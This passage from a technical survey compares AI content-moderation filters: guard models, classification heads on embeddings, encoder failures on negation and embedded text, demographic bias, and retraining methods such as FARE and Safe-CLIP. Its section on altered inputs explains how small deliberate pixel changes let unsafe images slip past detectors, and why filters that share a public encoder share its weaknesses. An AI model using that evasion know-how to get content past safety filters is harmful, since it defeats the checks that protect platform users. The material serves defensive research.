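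OmniGuard provides evidence of transfer between modalities. Zhu, Wen and colleagues left each modality out of training in turn and tested on it. F1 fell by 3.4 points for text, 2.3 for video and 1.5 for images, and rose slightly for audio. However, part of the audio test is a spoken version of a text benchmark, and the model had seen that benchmark's training prompts in writing. Success on that part is weak evidence that the model can classify screams or tone of voice.

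Neither of these teams tested Verma and colleagues' system. The closest comparison is Jiao and colleagues' work on text. They trained SIREN on the same four base models that Meta and Alibaba had turned into guard models, and its average F1 was 3 to 15 points higher than the guards'. But SIREN had trained on examples from the seven benchmarks used in the comparison, while the guards followed their developers' own definitions of harm. More convincingly, SIREN beat the eight-billion-parameter guard by an average of 11 points on a test of models' written reasoning that SIREN hadn't trained on.

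### Cost

For one set of test prompts, OMNIGUARD's head took 0.04 seconds. The fastest guard model, DuoGuard, took 4.85 seconds, about 120 times as long, and PolyGuard took 410 seconds. But the 0.04 seconds excludes the time the 70-billion-parameter model takes to produce the vectors. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that such heads add almost no computation if the model has already processed the text and the system has kept the right vectors. Otherwise, they need a full pass through the model.

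A platform that screens uploads would have to run that pass itself. Running Llama up to layer 57 uses about 70% of its layers, or roughly 50 billion parameters. DuoGuard has one billion parameters, so OMNIGUARD's text version would need around 50 times as much computing per token. The platform would do better with a small embedding model or a small guard.

The amount of computing a guard model needs depends heavily on how many tokens it generates. Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard needs about four times as much computing as SIREN even for a four-token verdict. That seems too high, because generating four tokens after a 200-token prompt adds only about 2% more arithmetic if the model stores its intermediate results. GuardReasoner-Omni generates about 177 tokens per verdict, which would nearly double the arithmetic and increase the delay even more, since the model produces tokens one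 at a time. Its developers had cut the length from about 280 tokens, with no loss of accuracy, by rewarding short correct answers.

### Explanations and new policies

A head returns only a number, while a written explanation can help a reviewer find the offending part of a long video or help a user understand a refusal. But the explanation isn't necessarily the reason for the verdict. Both teams gave a larger model the correct label, asked it to write reasoning that supported that label, and trained their guards on the result. The guards may have learned to write plausible justifications for verdicts they reach in some other way.

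Training with explanations improves accuracy only slightly. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained the same model on labels alone, its F1 was lower by 1.5 points on text, 1.2 on images, 1.6 on video and 2.1 on audio. But on two tests that combine text with video or audio, training on labels alone lowered accuracy, while training with explanations raised it. Those tests contain only unsafe items, so the difference is in recall.

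In principle, a guard model can follow a new policy as soon as someone writes it into the prompt, while a head needs new labels and retraining. Neither of these guards has been shown to do this. OmniGuard's prompt includes safety guidelines, but the model was trained with one fixed template and tested on existing benchmarks. GuardReasoner-Omni's prompt contains no policy, and its developers list differences between platforms and cultures as an unsolved problem. Some text guards, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, accept an operator's own rules. An operator whose rules change often should test a guard on the same item under two policies that require different verdicts.

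A head also depends on the model it was trained on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of such heads to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC barely changed. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed this without new labels. A separate guard model avoids the problem because it doesn't change when the chatbot does. It also works with chatbots whose hidden layers outsiders can't access.

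### When to use both

Large AI developers already combine the two designs. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic uses a linear head on Claude's own vectors to screen all traffic and passes what it flags to a stronger set of classifiers. Google DeepMind's head for Gemini passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination is more accurate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. (Checking 8% of equally long prompts would by itself cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all, so the two figures probably come from different comparisons.)

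A two-stage system makes the most sense for a chatbot with heavy traffic whose developer controls the model. If the head passes 8% of prompts to a guard that writes 177 tokens per verdict, the average is 14 tokens per prompt, and the other 92% of prompts have no added delay. The developer should set the head's threshold low, because the guard can clear a harmless prompt but never sees a harmful one that the head let through. OMNIGUARD's image head would have sent the guard almost none of the disguised text that Molmo couldn't read, so a better guard would have helped little. The developer should therefore send some inputs to the guard regardless of their scores, including a random sample and any input in a format or language that the main model handles poorly.

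A developer who receives a few thousand prompts a day can run the guard on all of them. A head alone is reasonable if the policy is stable, the developer has plenty of labelled examples of both kinds, and nobody needs an explanation straight away. The developer can still run a guard later on the few decisions that users appeal.

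## What the encoders miss, and whom they misjudge

Some of a filter's mistakes on ordinary posts start in the encoder. If "a man with a gun" and "a man without a gun" have almost the same vector, a classification head can't easily give them different scores. Researchers have studied such weaknesses mostly by testing how well encoders match pictures with captions. They have tested safety filters much less often, so the consequences for moderation often have to be inferred.

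### Word order and negation

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for ranking the right caption first in a batch, which it can usually do from the nouns alone. In the earlier example, a picture with a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption had a loss close to zero at a temperature of 0.01. If that caption is "a man with a gun" and the batch also contains "a man without a gun" with the same similarity, the probability of the right caption falls to one half and the loss rises to 0.69, so training would push the two captions apart. But web captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, and two captions with nearly the same words and opposite meanings almost never appear in the same batch.

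In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two standard search tests, and most models lost very little accuracy. The same models did badly when the answer depended on word order, as in the choice between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the correct caption in 56% of cases for spatial relations, 61% for verbs and 62% when the wrong caption swapped two objects' attributes, where guessing would give 50%.

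To fix this, the team added shuffled captions and look-alike pictures to the training batches. Later methods have improved further, but unevenly. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a gain over CLIP of 21.9% on word order but only 5.8% on matching attributes to objects.

Negation is harder still. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a test that includes multiple-choice questions with four descriptions of a picture. On one collection of photographs, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when that description named something present, but 3% of the time when it named something absent. Guessing would give 25%. The score can fall this far below chance because a wrong description can get a higher similarity score than the correct one.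 For a picture of a dog, "this image does not include a dog" mentions the dog, while the correct "this image does not include a cat" mentions something the picture lacks. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

Those results are nearly two years old. In *CORE* (September 2026), Song, Li and colleagues published NegBench scores for newer models. The table shows some of the multiple-choice scores, in per cent.

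| Model | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| UniME, 7 billion parameters | Embedding model built on a language model | 18 |
| SigLIP 2 | Separate encoders | 27 |
| GME, 7 billion | Embedding model built on a language model | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion | Embedding model built on a language model | 39 |
| VLM2Vec | Embedding model built on a language model | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion | Embedding model built on a language model | 53 |
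| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Language model that reads picture and text together | 74 |

Current embedding models still fail, although the best are well above chance. The comparison doesn't include Gemini Embedding 2 or any other model that also accepts audio.

The last row suggests that a language model gets somewhat worse at handling negation when developers turn it into an encoder. The evidence is mixed, because the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 41% before that conversion and 53% after it. Models that read picture and text together can also do poorly. Qwen's eight-billion-parameter reranker, which does so to reorder search results, scored 26%.

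The loss is more consistent for captions altered in other ways, such as by swapping two objects. *MLLMCLIP* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three language models picked the true caption in 85% to 95% of cases, while embedding models built on them did so in 67% to 83%. The language models had the advantage of comparing both captions side by side. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) shows exceptions, picture searches in which the embedding models Gemini Embedding 2 and Amazon's Nova 2 ranked the right picture first and the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't.

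Song and colleagues trained embedding models to reproduce a reranker's ordering of near-matches. This raised the eight-billion-parameter model's NegBench score from 39% to 50% but left the smaller model's score unchanged. They also found that shortening vectors from 1,536 numbers to 512 barely affected accuracy when a caption had a wrong attribute (77.7% to 77.3%), but lowered it from 62.3% to 58.9% when two attributes were swapped. An operator who shortens vectors may therefore keep the topic of a post but lose some information about who is doing what to whom.

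### Missing information or a bad comparison

A poor match between a picture and a caption doesn't prove that either vector lacks the relevant information, because the cosine between them can fail to reflect it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used artificial scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue cylinder. When CLIP chose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was correct in 50% to 56% of cases. But linear heads trained on the picture vectors alone identified a given object's attribute in 95% to 99% of new scenes, and heads trained on the text vectors did even better.

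Negation follows a similar pattern. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on an inner layer of CLIP's text encoder, and it distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. The classifier needed only to detect a word such as "no", not to work out what the caption denied, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a text shifted its vector by 0.31, in a fairly similar direction for different concepts, but ranking pictures by this shift gave an AUROC of only 0.70.

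These findings suggest that a trained head would work better as a safety filter than a list of typed concepts. A head trained on picture vectors can learn from labelled examples that a gun in a display case is harmless. A typed concept such as "a gun that is not in a museum" will probably match guns in museums too. However, none of these studies tested a harm filter, and real photographs contain far more than two objects.

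Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, offer a proof of why typed concepts handle exceptions so badly. They treat each direction in the space as a concept. Suppose two pictures show the same cat, and the second also shows a dog. Their similarities to the query "a cat without a dog" then differ by

*s*(cat only) − *s*(cat and dog) = −αβ

where α is how strongly the dog registers in the second picture and β is the query's value in the dog direction. Since α is positive, the cat-only picture ranks first only if β is negative. But the pictures that match such a query contain no dog, so their own value in that direction is zero. Pulling the query towards them therefore never gives β a reason to fall below zero. The query has a fixed length of 1, so the best value of β is exactly zero, and the two pictures tie.

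The proof covers only the pull between matching pairs. Contrastive training also pushes a query away from mismatched pictures, some of which contain dogs, and that could make β negative. Kim, Choi and colleagues argue that in practice this push teaches a general signal for negation instead of one for each object. They also assume that a picture can't have a negative amount of any concept, which may not hold for real encoders. A trained head avoids the problem entirely because it can learn negative weights.

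### Repairing negation

The most direct repair is to train on negated captions. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million captions, many of which mentioned absent objects, and fine-tuned CLIP on them. Its accuracy on questions about one set of photographs rose from 39% to 54%. Sammani and colleagues did about as well as the fine-tuned model on simple searches without changing CLIP's parameters. They shifted the text encoder's internal vectors in the direction of their negation classifier, trained on 4,000 captions and their negated versions. The top result satisfied the query 54% of the time, up from 45%, compared with 53% for the fine-tuned model.

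Splitting the query into wanted and unwanted concepts works better. Kim, Choi and colleagues score how well a picture matches the wanted concept, then subtract a penalty if the unwanted one appears. On collections in which many pictures contain both, this raised CLIP's mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, from 63.2 to 82.8 out of 100. Removing the unwanted concept from the query without applying a penalty gave 73.2.

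Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, also split captions into what they affirm and what they deny. This raised SigLIP 2's accuracy on NegBench questions from 25.1% to 84.8%. Their strongest results depend on comparing the four answer options, which a filter doesn't have. The method raised CLIP's accuracy from 39% to 79%, but only to 70% when it scored each option independently. It also took 4.6 times as long as plain CLIP on these questions. The method mainly detects objects, and finding a skier in a picture doesn't show whether "a skier not looking at the camera" is accurate.

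An operator can apply the same idea to a list of concepts. The operator would store "gun" and "museum display" separately instead of typing "guns, except in museums", then subtract a multiple of a picture's similarity to "museum display" from its similarity to "gun". The operator would need labelled pictures to set both the multiple and the threshold.

Written messages need separate tests because text encoders can miss negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that these encoders give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" similar vectors, because they learn a word's meaning from the words around it. A filter that compares messages with stored threats could therefore flag "I would never hurt you".

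Passing such cases to a guard model may not help. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent language models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 models and found a substantial drop in performance on negated questions about pictures. Neither study tested safety verdicts, but both give good reason to test any filter on pairs of threats and denials.

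### Words inside pictures

Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) gives the example of a poster about healthy habits for swimmers' parents, captioned with its own title. Reading the poster is the easiest way to match such a pair, so contrastive training teaches the image encoder to look for text. The words can then outweigh the rest of the scene. A news photograph of a protest might be embedded closer to other material about the slogan on a banner than to photographs of similar crowds.

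*Cure or Poison?* (2025) compares pictures with and without an added line of printed text. In CLIP's deeper layers, attention concentrated on the text, and the vectors of the two versions became less similar. In the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also reads pictures, their similarity stayed above 0.95. The paper attributes this to the encoder's training on scanned text and on documents that mix words with pictures. The attention measurements cover only 35 pictures with artificially added text, so they show how such text can dominate an embedding, but not how often this causes errors.

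A safety filter is likely to wrongly flag posters that warn against a harm. A leaflet about drug addiction names the same drugs as a dealer's advertisement, and a child-protection poster may describe abuse to encourage people to report it. For a sign that reads "no weapons beyond this point", the filter must also account for the negation. A head can learn to pass such pictures only if the encoder represents the difference between warning against a harm and promoting it, and the training set contains enough of them labelled harmless.

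None of these studies measured how often filters wrongly flag posters or news photographs. An operator could test whether the words in such pictures cause the errors by blurring the text in a sample of wrongly flagged ones and scoring them again. If most scores fall below the threshold, the words were probably responsible.

The opposite error is to miss harmful words on an innocent background, such as a sexual invitation to a child in a screenshot. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for this problem. An image classifier and an object detector first screen the picture in 11.7 milliseconds. Text-recognition software then reads any words at the picture's original resolution, and a language model with seven billion parameters assesses them together with the names of the detected objects. Both stages together take about 120 milliseconds.

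The language model may be able to tell a warning from an invitation, but it doesn't receive the picture, so it can't connect the words to a gesture or symbol that the detector has no label for. It also depends on accurate text recognition, and the programs that Breiteneder and colleagues tried on memes misread more than half the words.

### The same picture in a different context

A vector can capture an item's topic precisely without determining whether the item breaks a rule. A war photograph may be journalism when a newspaper publishes it and propaganda when an admirer of the killers does. If both post the same file, an image encoder gives both copies the same vector, and any head gives them the same score. Suppose 900 people share the photograph as news and 100 share it to celebrate the deaths. The head can flag all 1,000 posts, with a precision of 10%, or none of them, with a recall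 of zero. More training can't improve on these options, so the filter needs further information, such as the caption or the account's history.

Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty in text. A word that would be abuse from an outsider may be acceptable between members of a group, and the sentence alone may not show who is speaking. Medical nudity is often easier, because the picture shows an examination room or an anatomical label. A head can learn that exception, but only from labelled medical pictures. A training set of pornography and holiday photographs contains no examples that would teach it to treat a breast examination differently from other nudity.

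A guard model can at least make the decision easier to check. In one of their tests, Xu and colleagues ask each model for a one-sentence summary of the picture and a short reason for each category it flags. A reviewer who reads that a picture shows a mammogram can quickly overturn a verdict of sexual content. But a guard that receives only the picture has no more information than an encoder about who posted it or why.

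Standards also differ between cultures. A swastika can be a Nazi emblem or a Hindu or Buddhist religious symbol, depending on the setting. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected AI-generated pictures that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful, then scored them with Google's ShieldGemma 2, which rated 55.5% of them as safe.

The disagreement arises partly because the filter covers only sexual content, violence and dangerous content. Scope can't explain all of it, though, because pictures that participants considered sexually explicit were the hardest for the filter to detect. The participants may have had a stricter idea of what counts as explicit. The test also can't show how often the filter flags harmless local customs or symbols, because participants had judged every picture harmful. ShieldGemma 2 is a guard model, so heads on shared embeddings could do better or worse. With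 such heads, an operator can correct for regional differences with little extra computation by training a separate head for each region on labels from people who live there, using the same stored vectors.

### Photographs and generated images

A filter trained on photographs may also misjudge pictures from an image generator. Qu and colleagues compared photographs and other web images from LAION-5B with generated images from Lexica, a public gallery. The two kinds formed separate groups on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and the generated images were noisier and more complex by the team's measures. This is consistent with the lower F1 scores that MultiHeaded and the LAION detector each had on the kind of image missing from its training data.

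As with the modality gap, a constant difference between the two kinds of picture would shift every generated picture's total by the same amount. With a weight vector of length 80, a difference of 0.02 along the head's direction raises a harmless picture's score from 0.12 to 0.40. In practice, the difference is unlikely to be constant, so the order of the scores may change too.

The comparison in *UnsafeBench* doesn't isolate the effect of the generator. People who use Lexica probably ask for subjects and styles that differ from those common on the web, and either difference could separate the embeddings. A better-controlled test would have a generator recreate a set of labelled photographs.

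If AUROC stays high on generated pictures, resetting the threshold using harmless generated pictures should fix most of the problem. If AUROC falls, the head needs new training examples.

Disagreement over labels, another possible cause of poor scores, seems to be a minor one in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. Two people independently labelled its 400 generated images, and their agreement was 0.786 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker's low agreement with the final labels, 59%, was therefore mostly due to its own errors.

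### How training data misleads a filter about people

Suppose researchers collect comments by searching for abuse. Of the comments that mention a certain minority, 60% are abusive, compared with 10% of the others. If nothing else in the vector accounts for the difference, a head can lower its loss by adding

log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.1/0.9) = 2.6

to the total of every comment that mentions the group. A harmless comment with a total of −2 then gets 0.6, and its score rises from 0.12 to 0.65. People who write about their own lives as members of the group would be among the first to suffer. Adding many harmless comments about the group to the training data reduces this effect.

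Labels can also introduce bias. If annotators mistake a dialect's ordinary vocabulary for insults, the head learns to make the same mistake. If the same annotators also label the test set, the resulting false positives will count as correct, so only labels from people who know the dialect can reveal the problem.

Bell and colleagues measured higher false positive rates for some groups in a classifier of speech transcripts. The evidence on pictures is less direct, because much of it comes from studies of encoders. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise CLIP's cosine similarity between the picture and a written prompt. After 3,400 steps, the picture showed roughly what CLIP associates with the prompt.

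Some harmless prompts, including "a beautiful landscape" and "the map of the African continent", produced sexual images. The team also made 100 pictures for each of nine celebrities' names and ran them through the Stable Diffusion safety checker. The table shows the average number flagged per name, calculated from the team's results for three versions of CLIP with the same architecture.

| Training data | Five women | Four men |
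|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66 | 14 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 17 | 11 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 37 | 11 |

For one woman's name, the checker flagged 94 of the 100 pictures made with OpenAI's model. Several sexual words were also among those closest to her name in the embedding space. The differences between the rows suggest that training data strongly affects these associations, and Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier research that found explicit images in the smaller LAION collection. However, nine names are a small sample, and the averages don't show the large differences between individuals.

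The experiment also reveals gender stereotypes about work. A second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 pictures for "a successful student in university" as showing men, and all 100 pictures for a nurse on a children's ward as showing women.

These numbers aren't false positive rates for a safety filter, because the pictures were generated by optimisation and look quite unlike ordinary photographs, and many of the flagged ones may really have been sexual. The checker itself uses a CLIP encoder, so it could share the bias the team was trying to measure. Kazemi and colleagues warn that associations they found by generating pictures may not appear when CLIP is used in other ways.

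Still, even a small bias in an encoder could matter in a filter with a fixed threshold. In the earlier example of a concept list, harmless pictures averaged a similarity of 0.20 to a concept, and a threshold of 0.25 flagged 0.6% of them. If those were photographs of men, and harmless photographs of women averaged 0.21 with the same spread, the threshold would flag 2.3% of the photographs of women. A trained head could correct for the difference if its labelled examples included enough harmless pictures of women, but it could also widen the difference if most of its sexual examples showed women.

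The direction of a bias can be hard to guess. In Liang and colleagues' test, CLIP gave offensive labels to white faces more often than to Middle Eastern ones, though that doesn't show whom a filter for sexual or violent content would misjudge.

An operator can measure this by comparing false positive rates on harmless pictures of different groups in similar clothes and settings. With 2,000 pictures of each group, the rates in the example would produce about 12 false flags for men and 46 for women, too large a difference to be chance. Raising the threshold for everyone wouldn't remove the difference. At 0.26, the rates would fall to 0.13% and 0.62%, but a harmless picture of a woman would then be almost five times as likely to be flagged as one of a man, up from less than four times. A better repair is to add the wrongly flagged pictures, correctly labeled, to the head's training data. The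 operator can then check the result on a fresh sample from each group.

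## Altered inputs and retrained encoders

Besides the errors that occur on ordinary posts, filters can fail because someone deliberately altered a picture or recording, and a change too small for anyone to notice can defeat a filter. Developers can retrain an encoder to make it more stable against such changes. A different kind of retraining makes searches and generated pictures safer, but it may weaken a filter that uses the same encoder.

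### Why small changes can matter

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose the cosine between the picture's vector and the head's direction changes by 0.0001 per unit change in any one value, and someone changes every value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are random, most cancel out, and the cosine typically moves by 0.01 × 0.0001 × √150,528 = 0.0004. If they all push the cosine the same way, it moves by 0.01 × 0.0001 × 150,528 = 0.15, which is three times the gap of 0.05 between harmful and harmless items in the earlier example of a head on unit vectors.

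Real encoders behave roughly linearly over small changes to the input, so random noise may do little, while a deliberate change of the same size moves the embedding a long way. Ordinary contrastive training doesn't prevent this, because its loss doesn't compare a picture with a slightly altered copy. The same reasoning applies to sound, since 30 seconds of audio sampled 16,000 times a second contains 480,000 numbers.

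An encoder can assign nearly identical vectors to images that look very different to a person. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) generated images to match the CLIP vectors of 100 photographs. The results looked like noise, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.99 with CLIP, compared with 0.07 with DINO, an encoder trained only on images.

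Filters that use the same public encoder share its weaknesses. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LAION detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker use the same size of CLIP image encoder, so running both provides less protection than two independent filters would. A guard model may not be independent either, because most large models for pictures and text rely on CLIP's image encoder, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026).

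Keeping the classification head secret helps only a little. In Croce and colleagues' tests, alterations based on the public encoder alone cut the LAION detector's recall from 99.6% to 28.2%, while alterations based on the whole detector cut it to zero.

### Retraining for stability

Croce and colleagues defended against such changes by retraining CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE. For each training picture *x*, the program looks for the small alteration δ that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the unaltered picture. Training then reduces that distance. With φ<sub>0</sub> as the frozen original encoder and φ as the new one, the loss is

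*L* = max<sub>δ</sub> ‖φ<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − φ(*x* + δ)‖²

No colour value may change by more than 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The method needs no labels or captions, and the team made only two passes through ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary pictures.

One detector of sexual images gave each new picture the label of the most similar of 1,000 stored examples, half safe and half pornographic. The tests used ordinary and retrained CLIP encoders, on clean pictures and on pictures with changes of up to 8 steps. The changes were meant to make unsafe pictures look safe to the detector, and safe ones look unsafe. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the detector flagged.

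| Detector | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, altered | Safe, clean | Safe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 86.9 |
| Ordinary CLIP with stored examples | 99.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 100.0 |
| Retrained CLIP with stored examples | 98.4 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 43.6 |
| LAION detector or retrained CLIP | 99.8 | 91.0 | 10.4 | 90.7 |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same architecture and the same rule. Retraining raised recall on altered pictures from 4.2% to 82.8% and lowered recall on clean pictures by only one percentage point.

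Flagging a picture when either detector flags it raises recall on altered pictures to 91.0%. The team altered a separate copy of each picture for each detector, so a single copy altered to fool both should be no better at evading them. The figure applies only if whoever altered the pictures didn't know LAION's head. If they did, the LAION detector would add nothing, and recall would fall to about 82.8%, the retrained model's recall on its own.

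The combined rule wrongly flags 10.4% of clean, safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. If one upload in 100 is unsafe and nobody has altered any of the uploads, the combined rule would catch 20 more unsafe pictures per million uploads and wrongly flag 85,000 more safe ones. Even if people had altered a tenth of the unsafe pictures, it would catch only about 650 more than the LAION detector alone.

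Croce and colleagues consider this loss probably acceptable for cleaning a training set, where a missed image can do lasting harm. LAION used its detector to remove 176 million images from its collection. If the test pictures are typical, the combined rule would remove over 400 million additional harmless images, but billions would remain. On a social platform, the same errors would mean wrongly flagging users' posts. The combined rule also makes it easier to get someone else's harmless picture flagged by altering it, because the alteration has to fool only one detector. A larger set of examples would probably reduce the errors on clean pictures, since the LAION detector's head was trained on 240,000 images.

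An encoder that resists tiny, deliberate changes to its inputs may still be unstable under ordinary ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP often did worse than the standard one on natural variations in pictures, while SigLIP 2 did consistently better. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that the usual retraining weakens the encoder because, unlike CLIP's original training, it relies on a classification dataset, and proposes a method closer to the original. An operator should therefore test a retrained encoder on cropped, compressed and cluttered uploads before replacing the old one.

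### Moving unsafe inputs towards safe ones

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained an encoder that was meant to return a similar scene without the violence when someone searches for a violent one. They built a dataset called ViSU with 165,000 sets of four items: a safe picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. The safe pictures and captions came from an existing collection. A language model rewrote the captions to make them unsafe, and an image generator produced pictures to match the unsafe captions.

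Let *V* be the image encoder during retraining and *V*<sub>0</sub> a frozen copy of the original. For an unsafe picture *v*\* and its safe counterpart *v*, two of the losses are

*L*<sub>redirect</sub> = −cos(*V*(*v*\*), *V*<sub>0</sub>(*v*)) and *L*<sub>preserve</sub> = −cos(*V*(*v*), *V*<sub>0</sub>(*v*))

The first loss moves the unsafe picture's vector towards the safe picture's original vector. The second keeps the safe picture's vector where it was. The text encoder has the same two losses for captions. Two contrastive losses do the same across pictures and captions. One pairs unsafe pictures with safe captions and unsafe captions with safe pictures, and the other pairs safe pictures with their own captions. Training minimises a weighted sum of the four kinds of loss.

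When the team used unsafe captions to search a collection that included explicit photographs, retraining lowered the share of searches with an unsafe top result from 57.1% to 8.4%. Replacing Stable Diffusion's text encoder with the retrained one lowered the share of unsafe pictures generated from a standard set of risky prompts from 35.7% to 22.2%, as judged by two automatic classifiers.

*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., November 2025) identified two problems with this training. Some unsafe captions are paired with safe ones that match them badly. For example, "a deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" is paired with a caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. The contrastive loss also pushes the unsafe item away from every other safe caption in the batch, even those that would suit it better.

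SafeR-CLIP instead uses the original text encoder to find the safe caption *t*′ closest to each unsafe caption *t*\*. With *T*<sub>0</sub> as that encoder, the loss for an unsafe picture is

log(1 + exp[cos(*V*(*v*\*), *T*<sub>0</sub>(*t*\*)) − cos(*V*(*v*\*), *T*<sub>0</sub>(*t*′))])

If the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the unsafe caption and 0.20 to the safe one, the loss is 0.74. Swapping them lowers it to 0.64. The unsafe caption is now the only wrong answer, so this loss doesn't push the picture away from other safe captions. Training starts with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones later. It also keeps Safe-CLIP's preservation losses.

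Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP themselves for comparison, so its scores differ from the original ones. The table gives percentages.

| Test | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption finds its safe picture first, ViSU | 2.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| Same test on NSFWCaps, a new benchmark | 3.8 | 35.4 | 79.5 |
| Unsafe results in searches that include explicit photographs | 99.6 | 43.1 | 27.0 |
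| Unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion | 37.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ordinary pictures | 74.3 | 52.2 | 60.2 |

The large gain on NSFWCaps may overstate SafeR-CLIP's advantage, because the team kept only the pairs of safe and unsafe captions that were most alike, and SafeR-CLIP trains on pairs chosen in a similar way. In image generation, it is no safer than Safe-CLIP. Its clearest advantage over Safe-CLIP is that it loses less general ability, although its accuracy on ordinary pictures is still 14 points below CLIP's. Half of that loss may be mostly unrelated to unsafe content, since CLIP's accuracy fell to 67.3% when the team retrained it on the safe pairs alone.

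### Hiding harm or keeping it detectable

Safe-CLIP's redirection loss is lowest when an unsafe picture and its safe counterpart have the same vector, in which case no classification head could distinguish them. FARE's target is the original vector of the same picture, so any information in that vector about nudity or weapons should remain.

Croce and colleagues' results support this for FARE. In a harder version of their test, which added a third category for suggestive pictures, ordinary CLIP correctly classified 91.6% of the unsafe pictures and the FARE version 92.2%. A model trained for stability with ImageNet's object labels scored only 79.0%. With another architecture, the scores were 92.6% for ordinary CLIP, 94.8% for FARE and 32.2% for the label-trained model. Training for stability can therefore also destroy the signal a filter needs if the training target doesn't depend on that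 signal. ImageNet's labels name objects and animals, so an encoder can learn to predict them without representing nudity well.

The evidence on Safe-CLIP is less direct. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) embedded 23,172 safe and unsafe prompts and checked whether each prompt's five nearest neighbours had the same label. On average, 78% of neighbours did in CLIP and 60% did in Safe-CLIP; random mixing would give about 50%. So Safe-CLIP mixes safe and unsafe text much more than CLIP does.

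Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a collection that held both the safe and the unsafe version of each picture. With Safe-CLIP, the matching unsafe picture came first in 47.7% of searches and its safe counterpart in 8.0%, compared with 68.4% and 2.0% with CLIP. Safe-CLIP's vectors must therefore still contain a good deal of information about what makes a picture unsafe.

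Neither study reports training a harm classifier on Safe-CLIP's vectors, which would be the direct test. A linear head might still work well if a small but consistent difference remains between the vectors of safe and harmful content. Until someone has run that test on the operator's own data, it is sensible to use Safe-CLIP or SafeR-CLIP for search and generation and to run the filter on an encoder that hasn't had this training, which means encoding each item twice.

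### Separating safe and unsafe content by distance

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues took the opposite approach to Safe-CLIP and trained an encoder, HySAC, to keep unsafe content separate. HySAC uses hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from a central point. This suits hierarchies because a few general items can sit near the centre and many specific ones further out. HySAC treats an unsafe item as a more specific version of its safe counterpart, so a violent kitchen scene is treated as a special case of a kitchen scene.

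Starting from CLIP, the team trained HySAC on ViSU so that safe text lies nearest the centre, followed by safe pictures, unsafe text and unsafe pictures. A contrastive loss based on hyperbolic distance keeps matching items together. A second loss gives each general item a cone that opens away from the centre, and penalises the more specific item if it lies outside that cone. If φ is the item's angle from the cone's axis, ω is the angle from the axis to the cone's edge, and η is an adjustable multiplier, the penalty is

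max(0, φ − ηω)

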